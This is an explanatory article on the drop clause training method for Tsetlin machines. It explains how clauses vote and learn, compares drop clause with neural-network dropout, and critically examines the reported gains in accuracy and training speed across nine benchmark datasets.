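# Drop clause and the robustness of Tsetlin machines: the work of Ole-Christoffer Granmo and colleagues

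## How a Tsetlin machine learns, and why its rules become redundant

A Tsetlin machine is a machine learning model that classifies data by counting the votes of many short logical rules. Each rule is a list of conditions joined by AND, such as "the review contains *witty* and does not contain *dull*", and it votes only when every condition holds. The machine learns its rules from labelled examples through rewards and penalties, without the gradient calculations that train a neural network. Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a professor at the University of Agder in Norway, introduced the design in 2018. According to the online biography *About the author*, Granmo is also the founding director of the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research.

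Drop clause is a later change to the training procedure, meant to fix a weakness in the way the rules learn. It switches off a random share of the rules during each full pass through the training data. Jivitesh Sharma led the work, with Rohan Yadav, Granmo and Lei Jiao, all of the Agder centre. *Drop Clause*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2023, reported higher accuracy, faster training, clearer patterns and more robustness to altered inputs.

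### Clauses and votes

A Tsetlin machine takes a row of true-or-false features as its input. For a film review, the features can record which words occur. Each feature supplies two literals, the feature itself and its negation, so a vocabulary of four words (*witty*, *moving*, *dull*, *waste*) gives eight literals. A clause is an AND-rule over some selection of them. Half of the clauses vote for a class and half vote against it. In the AAAI paper's numbering the odd clauses vote for and the even ones against. Here are four of the clauses in an invented machine that has eight, where the class is "favourable review":

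| Clause | Rule | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *witty* AND NOT *dull* | for |
| 2 | *dull* AND NOT *witty* | against |
| 3 | *moving* AND NOT *waste* | for |
| 4 | *waste* | against |

"A witty and moving film" matches clauses 1 and 3. If clauses 5 to 8 do not match, the vote sum v (votes for minus votes against) is 2. "Witty dialogue, but a dull waste of an evening" matches only clause 4, so v is −1. The machine assigns the class whenever v is zero or more, so a tie counts as favourable. If there are several classes, each has its own set of clauses, and the machine chooses the class with the highest vote sum.

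A team of Tsetlin automata, one for each literal, determines which literals a clause contains. Each automaton is a counter that runs from 1 to 2N. In the lower half of that range it leaves its literal out of the clause, and in the upper half it puts the literal in. A reward moves the counter away from the middle, which makes the current choice firmer. A penalty moves it towards the middle, and repeated penalties can move it across. M. L. Tsetlin developed the automaton in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. In *The Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo (2018) starts every automaton at N or N + 1, right at the boundary, so the first clauses are random. The film-review machine needs 64 automata, eight for each of its eight clauses.

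### One training step

Training takes one labelled example at a time. The machine computes v, then decides at random, clause by clause, which clauses should receive feedback. For an example that belongs to the class, each clause receives feedback with probability

(T − v) / 2T

and for an example that does not belong to it, with probability

(T + v) / 2T.

T is the voting margin, which the user sets, and the formulas treat any v beyond T or −T as equal to that limit. If T = 4, the favourable review with v = 2 gives each clause a probability of (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25 of being updated. The probability would be 0.5 at v = 0 and zero at v = 4. The machine therefore updates its clauses mainly on examples that it gets wrong or barely gets right, and stops updating them on an example once the vote for the correct class reaches the margin.

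A Tsetlin machine learns from two kinds of feedback. According to the preprint of *Drop Clause* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2021), Type I produces patterns that occur frequently, and Type II makes those patterns discriminate between classes. On an example from the class, the for-clauses receive Type I and the against-clauses receive Type II. On any other example, the two types swap.

Suppose clause 1 receives Type I feedback on the review "A witty and moving film", which it matches. Four literals are true of this review (*witty*, *moving*, NOT *dull*, NOT *waste*), and the automaton for each moves one step towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, where s is the specificity setting. The other four literals are false, and the automaton for each moves one step towards exclusion with probability 1/s. With s = 4, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so clause 1 will tend to include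 *moving* and NOT *waste* if training continues with similar reviews.

When a clause does not match, Type I feedback moves each of its automata towards exclusion with probability 1/s, whatever the value of the literal. The clause loses conditions until it is general enough to match an input, and then it starts to include literals that are true of the inputs it matches.

These two movements settle how specific a clause becomes. Consider a clause that matches a share q of the examples on which it receives Type I feedback. Its included literals move up with probability q(s − 1)/s and down with probability (1 − q)/s, and the two are equal when q = 1/s. Left to Type I alone, a clause would therefore go on adding conditions until it matched about half of those examples with s = 2, the value that Sharma and colleagues used for film reviews from IMDb, and about a tenth with s = 10, their value for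 colour photographs. Granmo assumes, in line with this, that each sub-pattern to be learned occurs with a probability above 1/s. (Granmo also offers an optional setting that raises the upward probability to 1, which can help on some real datasets.)

Type II feedback deals with false matches. At an earlier stage, when clause 1 consisted of *witty* alone, the machine might have been shown "Witty dialogue, but a dull waste of an evening", labelled unfavourable. Clause 1 wrongly votes for and clause 4 votes against, so v = 0 and the tie rule classifies the review as favourable. With T = 4, each clause has a probability of (4 + 0)/8 = 0.5 of an update. If clause 1 is selected, every excluded literal that is false for this review, including NOT *dull* and NOT *waste*, moves one step towards inclusion, this time with certainty. Favourable reviews seldom contain *dull* or *waste*, so Type I feedback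 has already been moving those two literals towards inclusion, and they are likely to cross the boundary first. Once either does, as in "*witty* AND NOT *dull*", the clause no longer matches the review, and Type II feedback does not change clauses that do not match.

### Weights and images

Two extensions matter for the drop clause experiments. The first gives each clause an integer weight, so that it can cast several votes. In *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues (2019) start all weights at 1. A matching clause's weight rises by 1 when the clause receives Type I feedback and falls by 1 when it receives Type II, but never below 1. One clause with a large weight can then replace several identical ones.

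The same paper introduced the convolutional version, which handles images. Its clauses describe a small square patch instead of the whole image, and a clause matches the image if it fits at least one patch. A 6 × 6 image with a 3 × 3 window that moves one pixel at a time has 16 patches. Each patch also includes its coordinates as extra literals. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) explains that their encoding lets a clause cover a range of positions, so it can, for instance, detect a curved stroke anywhere in the upper left of a digit.

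Feedback refers to the literals of one input, but a clause may have matched on several patches. The machine therefore picks one of the matching patches at random and applies the ordinary rules to it. According to Granmo and colleagues, the random choice spreads the clauses over different parts of the image.

### The case for readable rules

Sharma and colleagues cite two papers to justify working on this kind of model instead of neural networks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a second model built to explain a black box cannot always agree with it, since a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Rudin also called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, pointing out that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes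 is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The network's label stayed the same, but the map of "important" pixels moved to a different part of the picture. Rudin's objection does not apply to a clause, because the rule one reads is the rule the machine computes, though long clauses can still be hard to read. The fragility result supports Sharma and colleagues less directly, because it concerns explanations of neural networks and does not show whether a small change of input would also activate a different set of clauses. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, whereas the drop clause experiments use text and images. For computer vision, Rudin grants that deep learning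 has major performance gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

### Where the redundancy comes from

Sharma and colleagues write that the standard Tsetlin machine's clauses "are prone to capture noisy and redundant patterns", which they call overfitting. Readable rules are less useful if many of them repeat one another or describe chance patterns in the training data.

The learning rule makes repetition easy because it never compares one clause with another. An automaton responds only to its own literal, the output of its own clause and whether that clause was selected for feedback. The only link between clauses is the vote sum. In the example above, v = 2 fell short of T = 4, so clauses 5 and 7, which also vote for the class, could still be updated on the review of the witty and moving film. Those updates would remove literals from them until they matched reviews of that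 kind, and either could well end up as a second copy of "*witty* AND NOT *dull*". Such a copy would raise v, which is what the training aims for here.

Some of this redundancy is deliberate. Granmo introduced T in 2018 to limit the number of clauses per pattern, so that feedback would stop once a few clauses had covered a pattern and the rest would be free to learn others. A year later, Granmo and colleagues recommended a larger T and more clauses, arguing that several clauses voting on the same pattern make learning more robust, as in an ensemble. The drop clause experiments use many clauses and a very large T. For IMDb, they used 10,000 clauses and T = 8,000. If half of the clauses vote for the class, they can supply at most 5,000 unweighted votes, so the machine could reach its margin only through clause weights. Feedback seldom stops under such settings, so more clauses can go on learning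 a common pattern for a long time.

Repetition does harm when new data differ from the training data. If clauses 2, 4, 6 and 8 all settled on "*dull* AND NOT *witty*", they might reject nearly every bad review in the training set. But a new review that calls a film "a waste" without using the word *dull* would match none of them. If no other clause matched either, v would be zero and the tie rule would classify the review as favourable. The training data may well have contained evidence for a rule about *waste*. As Sharma and colleagues put it, a machine can minimise its training error and still leave useful patterns unused.

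The obvious remedy is to have fewer clauses, and the authors tried it first. Performance fell. They give no figures for that trial, but the 2019 paper on the convolutional version has some for that version, before drop clause existed, as mean test accuracy in per cent on handwritten digits (MNIST), cursive Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST):

| Clauses per class | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
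|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98.82 | 92.75 | 88.25 |
| 1,000 | 99.14 | 94.89 | 89.42 |
| 8,000 | 99.33 | 96.08 | 91.18 |

Accuracy falls with every cut in the number of clauses, but Sharma and colleagues overstate the loss if they mean "a proportionate decrease in performance" literally. Going from 8,000 clauses to 250 removes 97% of them and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point on MNIST and about three points on each of the other two datasets. This could be further evidence of redundancy, since most of the clauses add so little. Still, some of the extra clauses help classify the harder images, and a user who simply chooses a smaller machine has no way to keep those while removing the duplicates.

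"Overfitting" is a slightly awkward name for this, because the word usually means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data, often with test accuracy falling as training continues. In 2018 Granmo had reported the reverse: test accuracy kept rising even as training accuracy approached 99.9%, which he contrasted with neural networks that lack proper regularization. Both accounts can be true, because a machine may keep improving slowly while many of its clauses duplicate one another. But the tables in the AAAI paper include neither training accuracies, which would be needed to measure overfitting, nor counts of duplicate clauses. The diagnosis rests on the authors' experience with the machine and on the learning rule, which does allow clauses to become redundant.

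Granmo and colleagues needed a way to keep the large number of clauses but stop them from relying on the same few patterns. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was a well-known technique for a similar problem in neural networks, and they adapted it to clauses.

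## Training with drop clause, and how it differs from dropout

Drop clause leaves the feedback rules alone and changes only which clauses take part. With drop probability p, training runs as follows:

1. At the start of an epoch, draw a number πj for every clause j. It is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
2. Go through the training examples in the usual way, but let only the clauses with πj = 1 vote and receive feedback.
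3. At the start of the next epoch, draw all the numbers again.
4. After the last epoch, set every πj to 1 and classify new inputs with the full set of clauses.

Sharma and colleagues put these numbers, the mask, into the voting equation. If Cj is 1 when clause j matches the input and 0 when it does not, the vote sum becomes

v = (π₁C₁ + π₃C₃ + … + πₙ₋₁Cₙ₋₁) − (π₂C₂ + π₄C₄ + … + πₙCₙ)

and the machine assigns the class if v ≥ 0. At p = 0 this is the standard Tsetlin machine. In the film-review machine, "A witty and moving film" matched clauses 1 and 3, so v was 2. In an epoch with π₁ = 0, v is 1, and with T = 4 the probability of an update rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

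The equation covers only the vote, but a dropped clause must also be excluded from feedback. Type I feedback removes conditions from clauses that do not match the input, so a program that only set the output of dropped clauses to 0 would gradually erase their rules. Sharma and colleagues describe drawing a set of clauses for training from a larger pool, which implies that the other clauses keep their rules unchanged until they are used again.

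### Why other clauses take over

The authors' explanation is that the active clauses have to do the work of the missing ones. The feedback formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that T = 10 and that ten clauses, each with one vote, match a common kind of favourable review. Then v = 10 and the update probability is (10 − 10)/20 = 0, so no clause learns anything more from these reviews. If five of the ten drop out for an epoch, v falls to 5 and the probability rises to (10 − 5)/20 = 0.25. Type I feedback now reaches active clauses that do not match the reviews, and these clauses can change until they do. (This is an illustration worked from the formulas, not an example from the paper.)

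Sharma and colleagues add that "the mobilized clauses may solve the task in a different way each time", which should make the machine more robust when every clause is back on. One reason to expect this is that a replacement clause starts from the rule it already has. If all the clauses that reject bad reviews by the word *dull* are off, an active clause that contains *waste* and some chance condition may only have to lose the chance condition to match a review that uses both words. It can keep *waste*, which gives the machine a second way to recognise such a review once the *dull* clauses are back on.

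But nothing in the formula favours a new rule over another copy of the old one. In fact, drop clause asks for more clauses per pattern. At p = 0.5, about twenty clauses must match a pattern before ten active ones do. More generally, if V is the vote sum with every clause on, the average vote sum under the mask is (1 − p)V. As long as v stays between −T and T, the average update probability on an example of the class is therefore

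(T − (1 − p)V) / 2T = (T′ − V) / 2T′, where T′ = T/(1 − p).

So drop clause at p = 0.5 gives each active clause, on average, as much feedback as a standard machine with twice the margin would. At p = 0.75, the equivalent margin is four times as large. If drop clause produces more varied rules than a larger margin does, the cause must be that the set of active clauses changes from one epoch to the next. Comparing drop clause with a standard machine at the equivalent margin T′ would test this, but Sharma and colleagues list only one T for each dataset.

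The jump from 0 to 0.25 also probably overstates how abrupt the effect was in their experiments. The IMDb experiment had about 5,000 for-clauses and a margin of 8,000, so with all weights at 1, the update probability could not fall below (8,000 − 5,000)/16,000, or about 0.19. At p = 0.75, about 1,250 for-clauses are active and the lowest possible value is about 0.42. Growing clause weights can bring v closer to the margin, but the average weight needed to reach it is 6.4 with drop clause, compared with 1.6 without it. Under these settings, feedback had not stopped before drop clause was applied, and drop clause mostly increases it.

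### Comparison with dropout

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, trained neural networks while switching off random units, together with all their connections. Each remaining set of units forms a "thinned" network, and all the thinned networks share the same weights. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Dropout | Drop clause |
|---|---|---|
| What it switches off | Hidden units, often some inputs too | Clauses |
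| When the mask changes | At every training example | At every epoch |
| Meaning of p | Chance of keeping a unit | Chance of dropping a clause |
| At test time | All units on, outgoing weights multiplied by p | All clauses on, no rescaling |
| Training time | Usually 2–3 times longer | Shorter epochs |
| Intended remedy for | Co-adapted units | Redundant clauses |

Dropout changes its mask far more often than drop clause does. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 100 epochs involve six million draws with dropout and 100 with drop clause. With dropout, a hidden unit never has time to adjust to one particular set of active units. Drop clause keeps the same clauses active for a whole epoch, which gives replacements for the dropped clauses time to form, since an automaton may need many steps to cross its boundary. Software can also skip the inactive clauses for the entire epoch. Sharma and colleagues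 report no trial with a fresh mask for each example, so it is unclear whether an epoch is the best interval.

Dropout needs rescaling because each layer feeds the next. If half of the units are off during training and all are on at test time, the next layer receives about twice as much input as it did in training. Multiplying the weights by p restores the average. The rescaled network approximates the combined prediction of all the thinned networks. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 sampled networks to match it.

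A Tsetlin machine only checks whether v is negative or which class has the highest v. Switching all the clauses on makes the vote sums larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − p), but a common factor changes neither result. And because votes simply add up, the full vote sum is exactly proportional to the average over all possible masks of the trained clauses. (Rescaling would matter in the regression version of the machine, where the vote sum determines a number.)

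The two papers measure training time differently. Srivastava and colleagues refer to the whole run, which takes longer with dropout because every example in effect trains a different network and the updates are noisy. Sharma and colleagues measure the time per epoch, which falls with drop clause because there are fewer clauses to process. A run with drop clause could still need more epochs, for the same reason that dropout does.

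#### Co-adapted units and redundant clauses

The two methods also address nearly opposite problems. In a neural network, training adjusts each unit according to what all the others are doing, so units can learn to correct one another's mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues call this co-adaptation. It works on the training data but tends to fail on new data. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units. In networks trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues found that single units appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots when trained with dropout, but did not seem to detect anything meaningful without it.

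Redundant clauses do not depend on one another in this way. If ten clauses contain the same rule and five of them drop out, the other five still give the right answer, with a smaller majority. Srivastava and colleagues considered whether a network could become robust to dropout by making many copies of each unit. They called this a poor solution, comparing it to sending the same message repeatedly over a noisy line. A standard Tsetlin machine already tends to make such copies, so the case for dropout does not automatically apply to it. Drop clause has to work by changing the vote sum, which restores feedback that the copies would otherwise have reduced or stopped.

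Tsetlin machines have something like co-adaptation, though Sharma and colleagues do not discuss it. When clause 1 consisted only of *witty*, it voted wrongly on "Witty dialogue, but a dull waste of an evening", but clause 4 cancelled that vote, and each clause had a 0.5 chance of an update. If clause 4 is dropped for the epoch, v rises to 1 and the chance to 0.625, so clause 1 is more likely to receive the Type II feedback that corrects it. This is closer to what dropout does in a neural network, and it may account for some of the benefit of drop clause.

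#### Two remarks about randomness

Drop clause and dropout both add randomness to training, so Sharma and colleagues are wrong to contrast them on this point when they write, "Unlike dropout, DC [drop clause] induces stochasticity in TM [Tsetlin machine] learning". Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as adding noise to the hidden units, and think this randomness is probably what prevents overfitting. They also found that multiplying each unit's output by a random number drawn from a normal distribution worked about as well as switching units off. Sharma and colleagues may mean only that dropout is not a method for Tsetlin machines. Elsewhere they call the two methods similar.

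The standard machine already chooses at random which clauses to update on each example, and its automata also move at random. Drop clause adds to this randomness rather than introducing randomness for the first time. *Human Interpretable AI* (2021), the preprint, more accurately calls this "additional stochasticity". The new effect of drop clause is that an inactive clause loses its vote. In the standard machine, a clause that gets no feedback still votes, so it can still keep v near the margin and hold back learning in the other clauses.

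Sharma and colleagues also compare drop clause with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. They point out that gradient descent samples the data, whereas drop clause samples parts of the model. This is correct, but it is also true of dropout, which samples units. They add that p lets the user adjust the amount of randomness in drop clause. This difference is less convincing, because the user can also adjust the randomness of gradient descent by changing the batch size, since larger batches give less noisy updates.

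### Convergence

The AAAI paper states that a machine with drop clause "still retains its convergence properties". Convergence here means that, with unlimited training examples, the clauses settle on the correct rule with probability 1. Granmo, Jiao and others had proved this for the standard machine in some very small cases. In the one-bit case, the output copies or inverts a single input, and in the XOR case, it is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

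Sharma and colleagues leave the details for drop clause to the paper's supplementary material. A simple argument for the claim treats dropping as random down-sampling. A clause that is off for an epoch misses that epoch's examples, so in effect it trains on a random sample of the data. If the supply of data is unlimited, so is the sample, and on this view the clause eventually learns what it would have learned without dropping, only more slowly.

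That reasoning is not a proof, because it covers only one clause at a time. Dropping a clause also changes v, which determines how often the remaining clauses receive feedback. In the one-bit case this effect may be harmless, since all the for-clauses have the same rule to learn and extra feedback pushes them towards it.

XOR is harder because the clauses must divide between two patterns. Suppose T = 2 and a machine has four for-clauses, two of them "x₁ AND NOT x₂" and two "x₂ AND NOT x₁". In the standard machine, each pattern gets two votes, which reaches the margin, so these clauses stop changing. With p = 0.5, both clauses for x₁ are off in a quarter of the epochs. When an example with only x₁ true comes up in one of those epochs, v is 0 (assuming no votes against) and each active for-clause has a 0.5 chance of feedback. Any active clauses for x₂ do not match the example, so Type I feedback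 starts to remove their conditions. If both are active, their own pattern still has its two votes, so they get no feedback that would restore those conditions and can lose a correct rule.

The same process that lets clauses take over can therefore keep the machine from converging. Adding clauses makes this less likely, but with any finite number there is some chance that fewer than T of the clauses for a pattern are active. A full proof would need either a looser definition of convergence, such as being correct in most epochs, or a p that falls to zero during training. A proof built on the small cases above would still cover only one or two inputs. General results are difficult even for the standard machine, because the feedback on one literal depends on which other literals its clause contains. Evidence that drop clause trains reliably on real datasets therefore has to come from experiments.

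### Choosing p

Sharma and colleagues tried p = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the best value differed by task:

| Best p | Datasets |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
| 0.5 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs), TREC (questions sorted by type) |
| 0.75 | IMDb and MR (film reviews), R8 and R52 (Reuters news by topic) |

For the four datasets in the last row, the best value of p was the highest one tried, so a larger value might have worked better. Machine size does not explain the pattern. R8 did best with about 750 of its 3,000 clauses active in an epoch, and MNIST with about 6,000 of 8,000. Perhaps text has more alternative cues than digits do, so a quarter of the clauses can still learn something useful, but the authors do not test any explanation.

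Research on dropout suggests a fairer way to compare values of p. When Srivastava and colleagues kept the size of a network fixed, dropping too many units left too few to learn the task. They then made the network larger as they dropped more units, so that the expected number of active units stayed the same. With 10% of units kept, this reduced the error on MNIST from 2.7% to 1.7%. Their rule of thumb is to divide the best size for a network without dropout by the share of units kept. For a Tsetlin machine, that would mean n/(1 − p) clauses, or four times as many at p = 0.75. The extra clauses would use up most of the time saved per epoch, so a user has to decide whether speed or accuracy matters more.

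Srivastava and colleagues recommend choosing the dropout rate on a validation set (labelled data kept out of training) or using 0.5. For drop clause, 0.5 is a reasonable first guess, as it beat p = 0 on all nine datasets. But the best value varied enough that a validation set is still worth using. It is also worth retuning T at the same time, since a larger p acts partly like a larger margin.

### Software

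The AAAI paper links to its code under an anonymous GitHub account. The code is written in PyCUDA, a Python interface for programming NVIDIA graphics processors. TMU, the Agder centre's general library, is the better starting point for new work, and it also runs on ordinary processors. CAIR's *TMU* lists drop clause among the library's features. Development has slowed, with 18 of the repository's 1,143 commits made in the latest year counted, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tmu* page. The current release on PyPI's *tmu* page, version 0.8.3, dates from March 2024.

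Other libraries offer less. According to Ecosyste.ms, the documentation of pyTsetlinMachine, an older package from the same centre, cites drop clause. green-tsetlin supports only selected features, and its PyPI page refers users who want the latest research methods to TMU.

The newest option is torchtsetlin, a PyTorch library by Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026). They mention drop clause as an existing way to regularise a Tsetlin machine but do not list it among the library's features. On eight of their ten benchmarks, torchtsetlin trained 10 to 81 times faster than TMU on the same graphics processor. Skipping three quarters of the clauses can make an epoch at most about four times faster, so someone who mainly wants shorter training would gain more by switching to torchtsetlin than by turning on drop clause in TMU. Adding drop clause to torchtsetlin would take some programming, but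 the library stores its automata as ordinary PyTorch data, and users can add new variants without writing C or CUDA code.

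## Checking the claims of higher accuracy, faster training and clearer patterns

Sharma and colleagues tested drop clause on nine datasets, and at the best value of p it raised test accuracy on all of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, the gain in percentage points, and the share of the standard machine's errors that drop clause removed:

| Dataset | Standard (p = 0) | Drop clause (best p) | Gain | Errors removed |
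|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.2 | 91.27 (0.75) | 4.07 | 32% |
| R8 | 96.16 | 98.94 (0.75) | 2.78 | 72% |
| R52 | 89.14 | 92.75 (0.75) | 3.61 | 33% |
| MR | 75.14 | 78.67 (0.75) | 3.53 | 14% |
| TREC | 88.05 | 90.5 (0.5) | 2.45 | 21% |
| MNIST | 99.3 | 99.45 (0.25) | 0.15 | 21% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5 | 92.5 (0.25) | 1.0 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.3 | 75.1 (0.5) | 5.8 | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5 | 45.2 (0.5) | 9.7 | 15% |

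The abstract's "up to 10% increase in accuracy" is the CIFAR-100 gain of 9.7 points, rounded up. The median gain is about 3.5 points. The machine also does worst on CIFAR-100, misclassifying more than half of the images even with drop clause.

The MNIST gain amounts to 15 of the 10,000 test images and lies within the ±0.25 points that Sharma and colleagues report for their result. They do not define the ±, and they give none for the standard machine. In 2019, Granmo and colleagues had already reached a peak of 99.4% on MNIST without drop clause, which leaves a difference of 0.05 points. Their peak on Fashion-MNIST was 91.5%, the same as the baseline in the drop clause paper, so the one-point gain on that dataset looks sounder. In a result that is in the preprint but not the AAAI paper, Sharma and colleagues reached 97.6% with drop clause on the Japanese characters of Kuzushiji-MNIST, averaged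 over 100 runs, compared with a peak of 96.31% in 2019.

The results at intermediate values of p are good evidence that the effect is real. Accuracy on IMDb rises with each increase in p, from 87.2% to 88.3%, 89.6%, 90.4% and 91.27%. R8, R52 and MR show the same pattern, which is unlikely to occur by chance on all four datasets. But too high a p can reduce accuracy. At p = 0.75, accuracy on MNIST falls to 98.2%, which means 180 errors instead of 70, and accuracy on Fashion-MNIST drops slightly below its baseline.

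Sharma and colleagues describe no validation set for choosing p, so they seem to have picked the best value by its test accuracy. This favours drop clause, because its result is the best of four settings, while the standard machine has only one. If the four settings were equally good and each result varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best result would be about a quarter of a point too high on average. That is enough to explain the MNIST gain but not the CIFAR gains. The text results have no ± values to judge them by. TREC has only 500 test questions, so its gain of 2.45 points corresponds to about 12 questions.

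### The standard machine on IMDb

Any gain over the standard machine also depends on how well that machine was set up. Three other groups of experiments give figures for IMDb, though none tested drop clause. In the torchtsetlin benchmark of November 2026, Thambawita and colleagues ran several libraries with published settings and no tuning. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the voting margin with an explicit loss function, so that a clause's chance of feedback depends on how much flipping the clause's output would change the loss. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of literals per clause.

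| Experiment | Machine | IMDb accuracy (%) | Epoch reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Standard | 87.2 | Not stated |
| | Drop clause, p = 0.75 | 91.27 | Not stated |
| Thambawita and colleagues | Standard, in TMU | 88.39 | Last |
| | Standard, in torchtsetlin | 88.29 | Last |
| Shende and colleagues | Standard update rule | 85.52 | Last |
| | Loss-guided | 88.61 | Last |
| Abeyrathna and colleagues | Standard | 84.23 | Best |
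| | At most 64 literals per clause | 87.73 | Best |

Drop clause gives the highest accuracy in the table, 91.27%. But the standard machine's accuracy ranges from 84.23% to 88.39%, a spread as large as the gain from drop clause. The experiments differ in their word features and in s, among other things, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The gain from drop clause would be 2.9 points instead of 4.1 if measured against the untuned TMU result.

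Three quite different changes to the training each added between three and four points on IMDb. The standard machine evidently had room to improve at the settings used, so a gain of this size does not by itself show that drop clause works by making the patterns more varied.

The last column of the table shows results for PyTsetlinMachineCUDA, an older library from Agder that Thambawita and colleagues also ran. On IMDb, it peaked near 88% with every random seed, then oscillated from epoch to epoch and finished at 81.27% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.45. Judged by its best epoch, it is level with TMU, but its final epoch is about seven points worse. That difference is larger than any gain from drop clause except the one on CIFAR-100.

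Sharma and colleagues describe their image results as "peak" accuracies and their text results as averages. Peak accuracies are fair for comparing two machines if both are equally stable, but drop clause might change how stable training is, and peak accuracies would not show this. They also overstate the accuracy a user can expect, because someone without the test labels cannot know which epoch was best.

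### Training time

The drop clause paper claims that the method makes learning two to four times faster. Its only pair of timings is for CIFAR-10, where p = 0.5 cut the time per epoch from 61.83 to 32.58 seconds. That is 1.9 times faster, close to the factor of 2 expected from halving the active clauses.

The two timings give a rough estimate of the epoch time at other values of p, if that time consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of active clauses. Halving the clauses saved 29.25 seconds, so the full set of clauses accounts for about 58.5 seconds and everything else for about 3.3. At p = 0.75, an epoch would then take about 18 seconds, 3.4 times faster than the standard machine. At p = 0.25, the best value for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it would be only about 1.3 times faster. For text, the authors report a reduction proportional to p but give no times.

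These are times per epoch, and a run with drop clause may need more epochs to reach a given accuracy. If each clause needed as much training as before, 100 standard epochs would become 200 at p = 0.5. On the CIFAR-10 timings, that is 103 minutes compared with 109, and the saving would be gone. The machine could also learn faster per epoch, since the active clauses receive more feedback. A plot of accuracy against elapsed time would show whether training is faster overall, but the paper does not include one.

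Thambawita and colleagues found a case in which work per epoch was a poor guide to total training time. Their library can process training images in batches, and large batches need more epochs to converge. Their convolutional machine with 64,000 clauses per class took 14.1 hours to reach its best epoch using batches of 1,024 images, but 1.75 hours using batches of 16.

Drop clause does not speed up classification after training, because all the clauses are on again.

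### Comparisons with other models

Sharma and colleagues compare drop clause with four older methods: support vector machines, random forests, nearest neighbours and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Drop clause beats all four by a wide margin on every dataset for which the paper gives results. But Sharma and colleagues ran the older methods with default settings, whereas they chose drop clause's number of clauses, T, s and p for each group of datasets. Some of the scores also suggest a problem with the setup. MR has only two classes, yet nearest neighbours scored 39.1% on it, worse than guessing, and the support vector machine scored 52.2%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a tuned classical method would perform.

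The neural networks are tougher competition. The next table sets drop clause beside the best neural network that the authors list for each dataset:

| Dataset | Drop clause | Best neural network listed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 91.27 | 95.4 (BERT-Large) |
| R8 | 98.94 | 97.4 (S²GC) |
| R52 | 92.75 | 94.5 (S²GC) |
| MR | 78.67 | 79.24 (BERT-Large) |
| TREC | 90.5 | 95.6 (BERT-Large) |
| MNIST | 99.45 | 99.06 (Maxout) |
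| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5 | 91.66 (AlexNet-DFA) |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1 | 86.8 (Maxout) |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.2 | 59.52 (Maxout) |

BERT-Large is a language model pretrained on a large body of text, S²GC works on graphs, and Maxout is a 2013 design meant for use with dropout. AlexNet-DFA is an image network trained by a faster substitute for the usual gradient method. Drop clause comes first on three of nine datasets. On IMDb and CIFAR-10, its error rate is nearly twice the best method's.

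The Tsetlin machine does better against smaller networks. Adding drop clause moved it from behind to ahead of a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads text word by word in both directions, on IMDb, R8, R52 and MR. On CIFAR-10, the version with drop clause beat a binarised neural network (63.45%) and practically matched Hybrid-ViN, a slimmed-down transformer (75.26%). It also beat BERT-Large on R8 and R52, but so did the LSTM, which suggests that the BERT-Large scores on those datasets were not very strong.

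The neural networks in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, so the paper's phrase "state-of-the-art" refers to models of that period. *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025) cites the drop clause paper to support the claim that Tsetlin machines sometimes outperform "recent attention-based neural networks". This is true of R8 and R52, but the summary omits that BERT-Large did better on the other three text datasets.

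Granmo and colleagues argue that their machine is much simpler, with a few thousand clauses to BERT-Large's 340 million parameters. It uses only the words in the training data, with no pretraining. But a clause is a much bigger unit than a parameter. The IMDb machine in the torchtsetlin benchmark had 20,000 clauses over 10,000 literals, which makes 200 million automata, although each takes up only one byte. A trained machine needs far less memory because it only has to store the literals its clauses include.

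#### Gains from dropout

Sharma and colleagues also point out that dropout raised the accuracy of basic convolutional networks by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100, while drop clause raised the Tsetlin machine's by about 6 and 10. The networks started with much higher accuracy, so they had fewer errors to remove. In the 2014 dropout paper, the error rate fell from 15.60% to 12.61% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.48% to 37.20% on CIFAR-100. Dropout therefore removed 19% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, about the same as drop clause, which removed 19% and 15%.

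The two methods did equally well on this measure. Other measures are also reasonable, since the last errors on a dataset are often the hardest to remove, but this result shows that drop clause's larger gains in percentage points do not make it the stronger method.

### Later results on images

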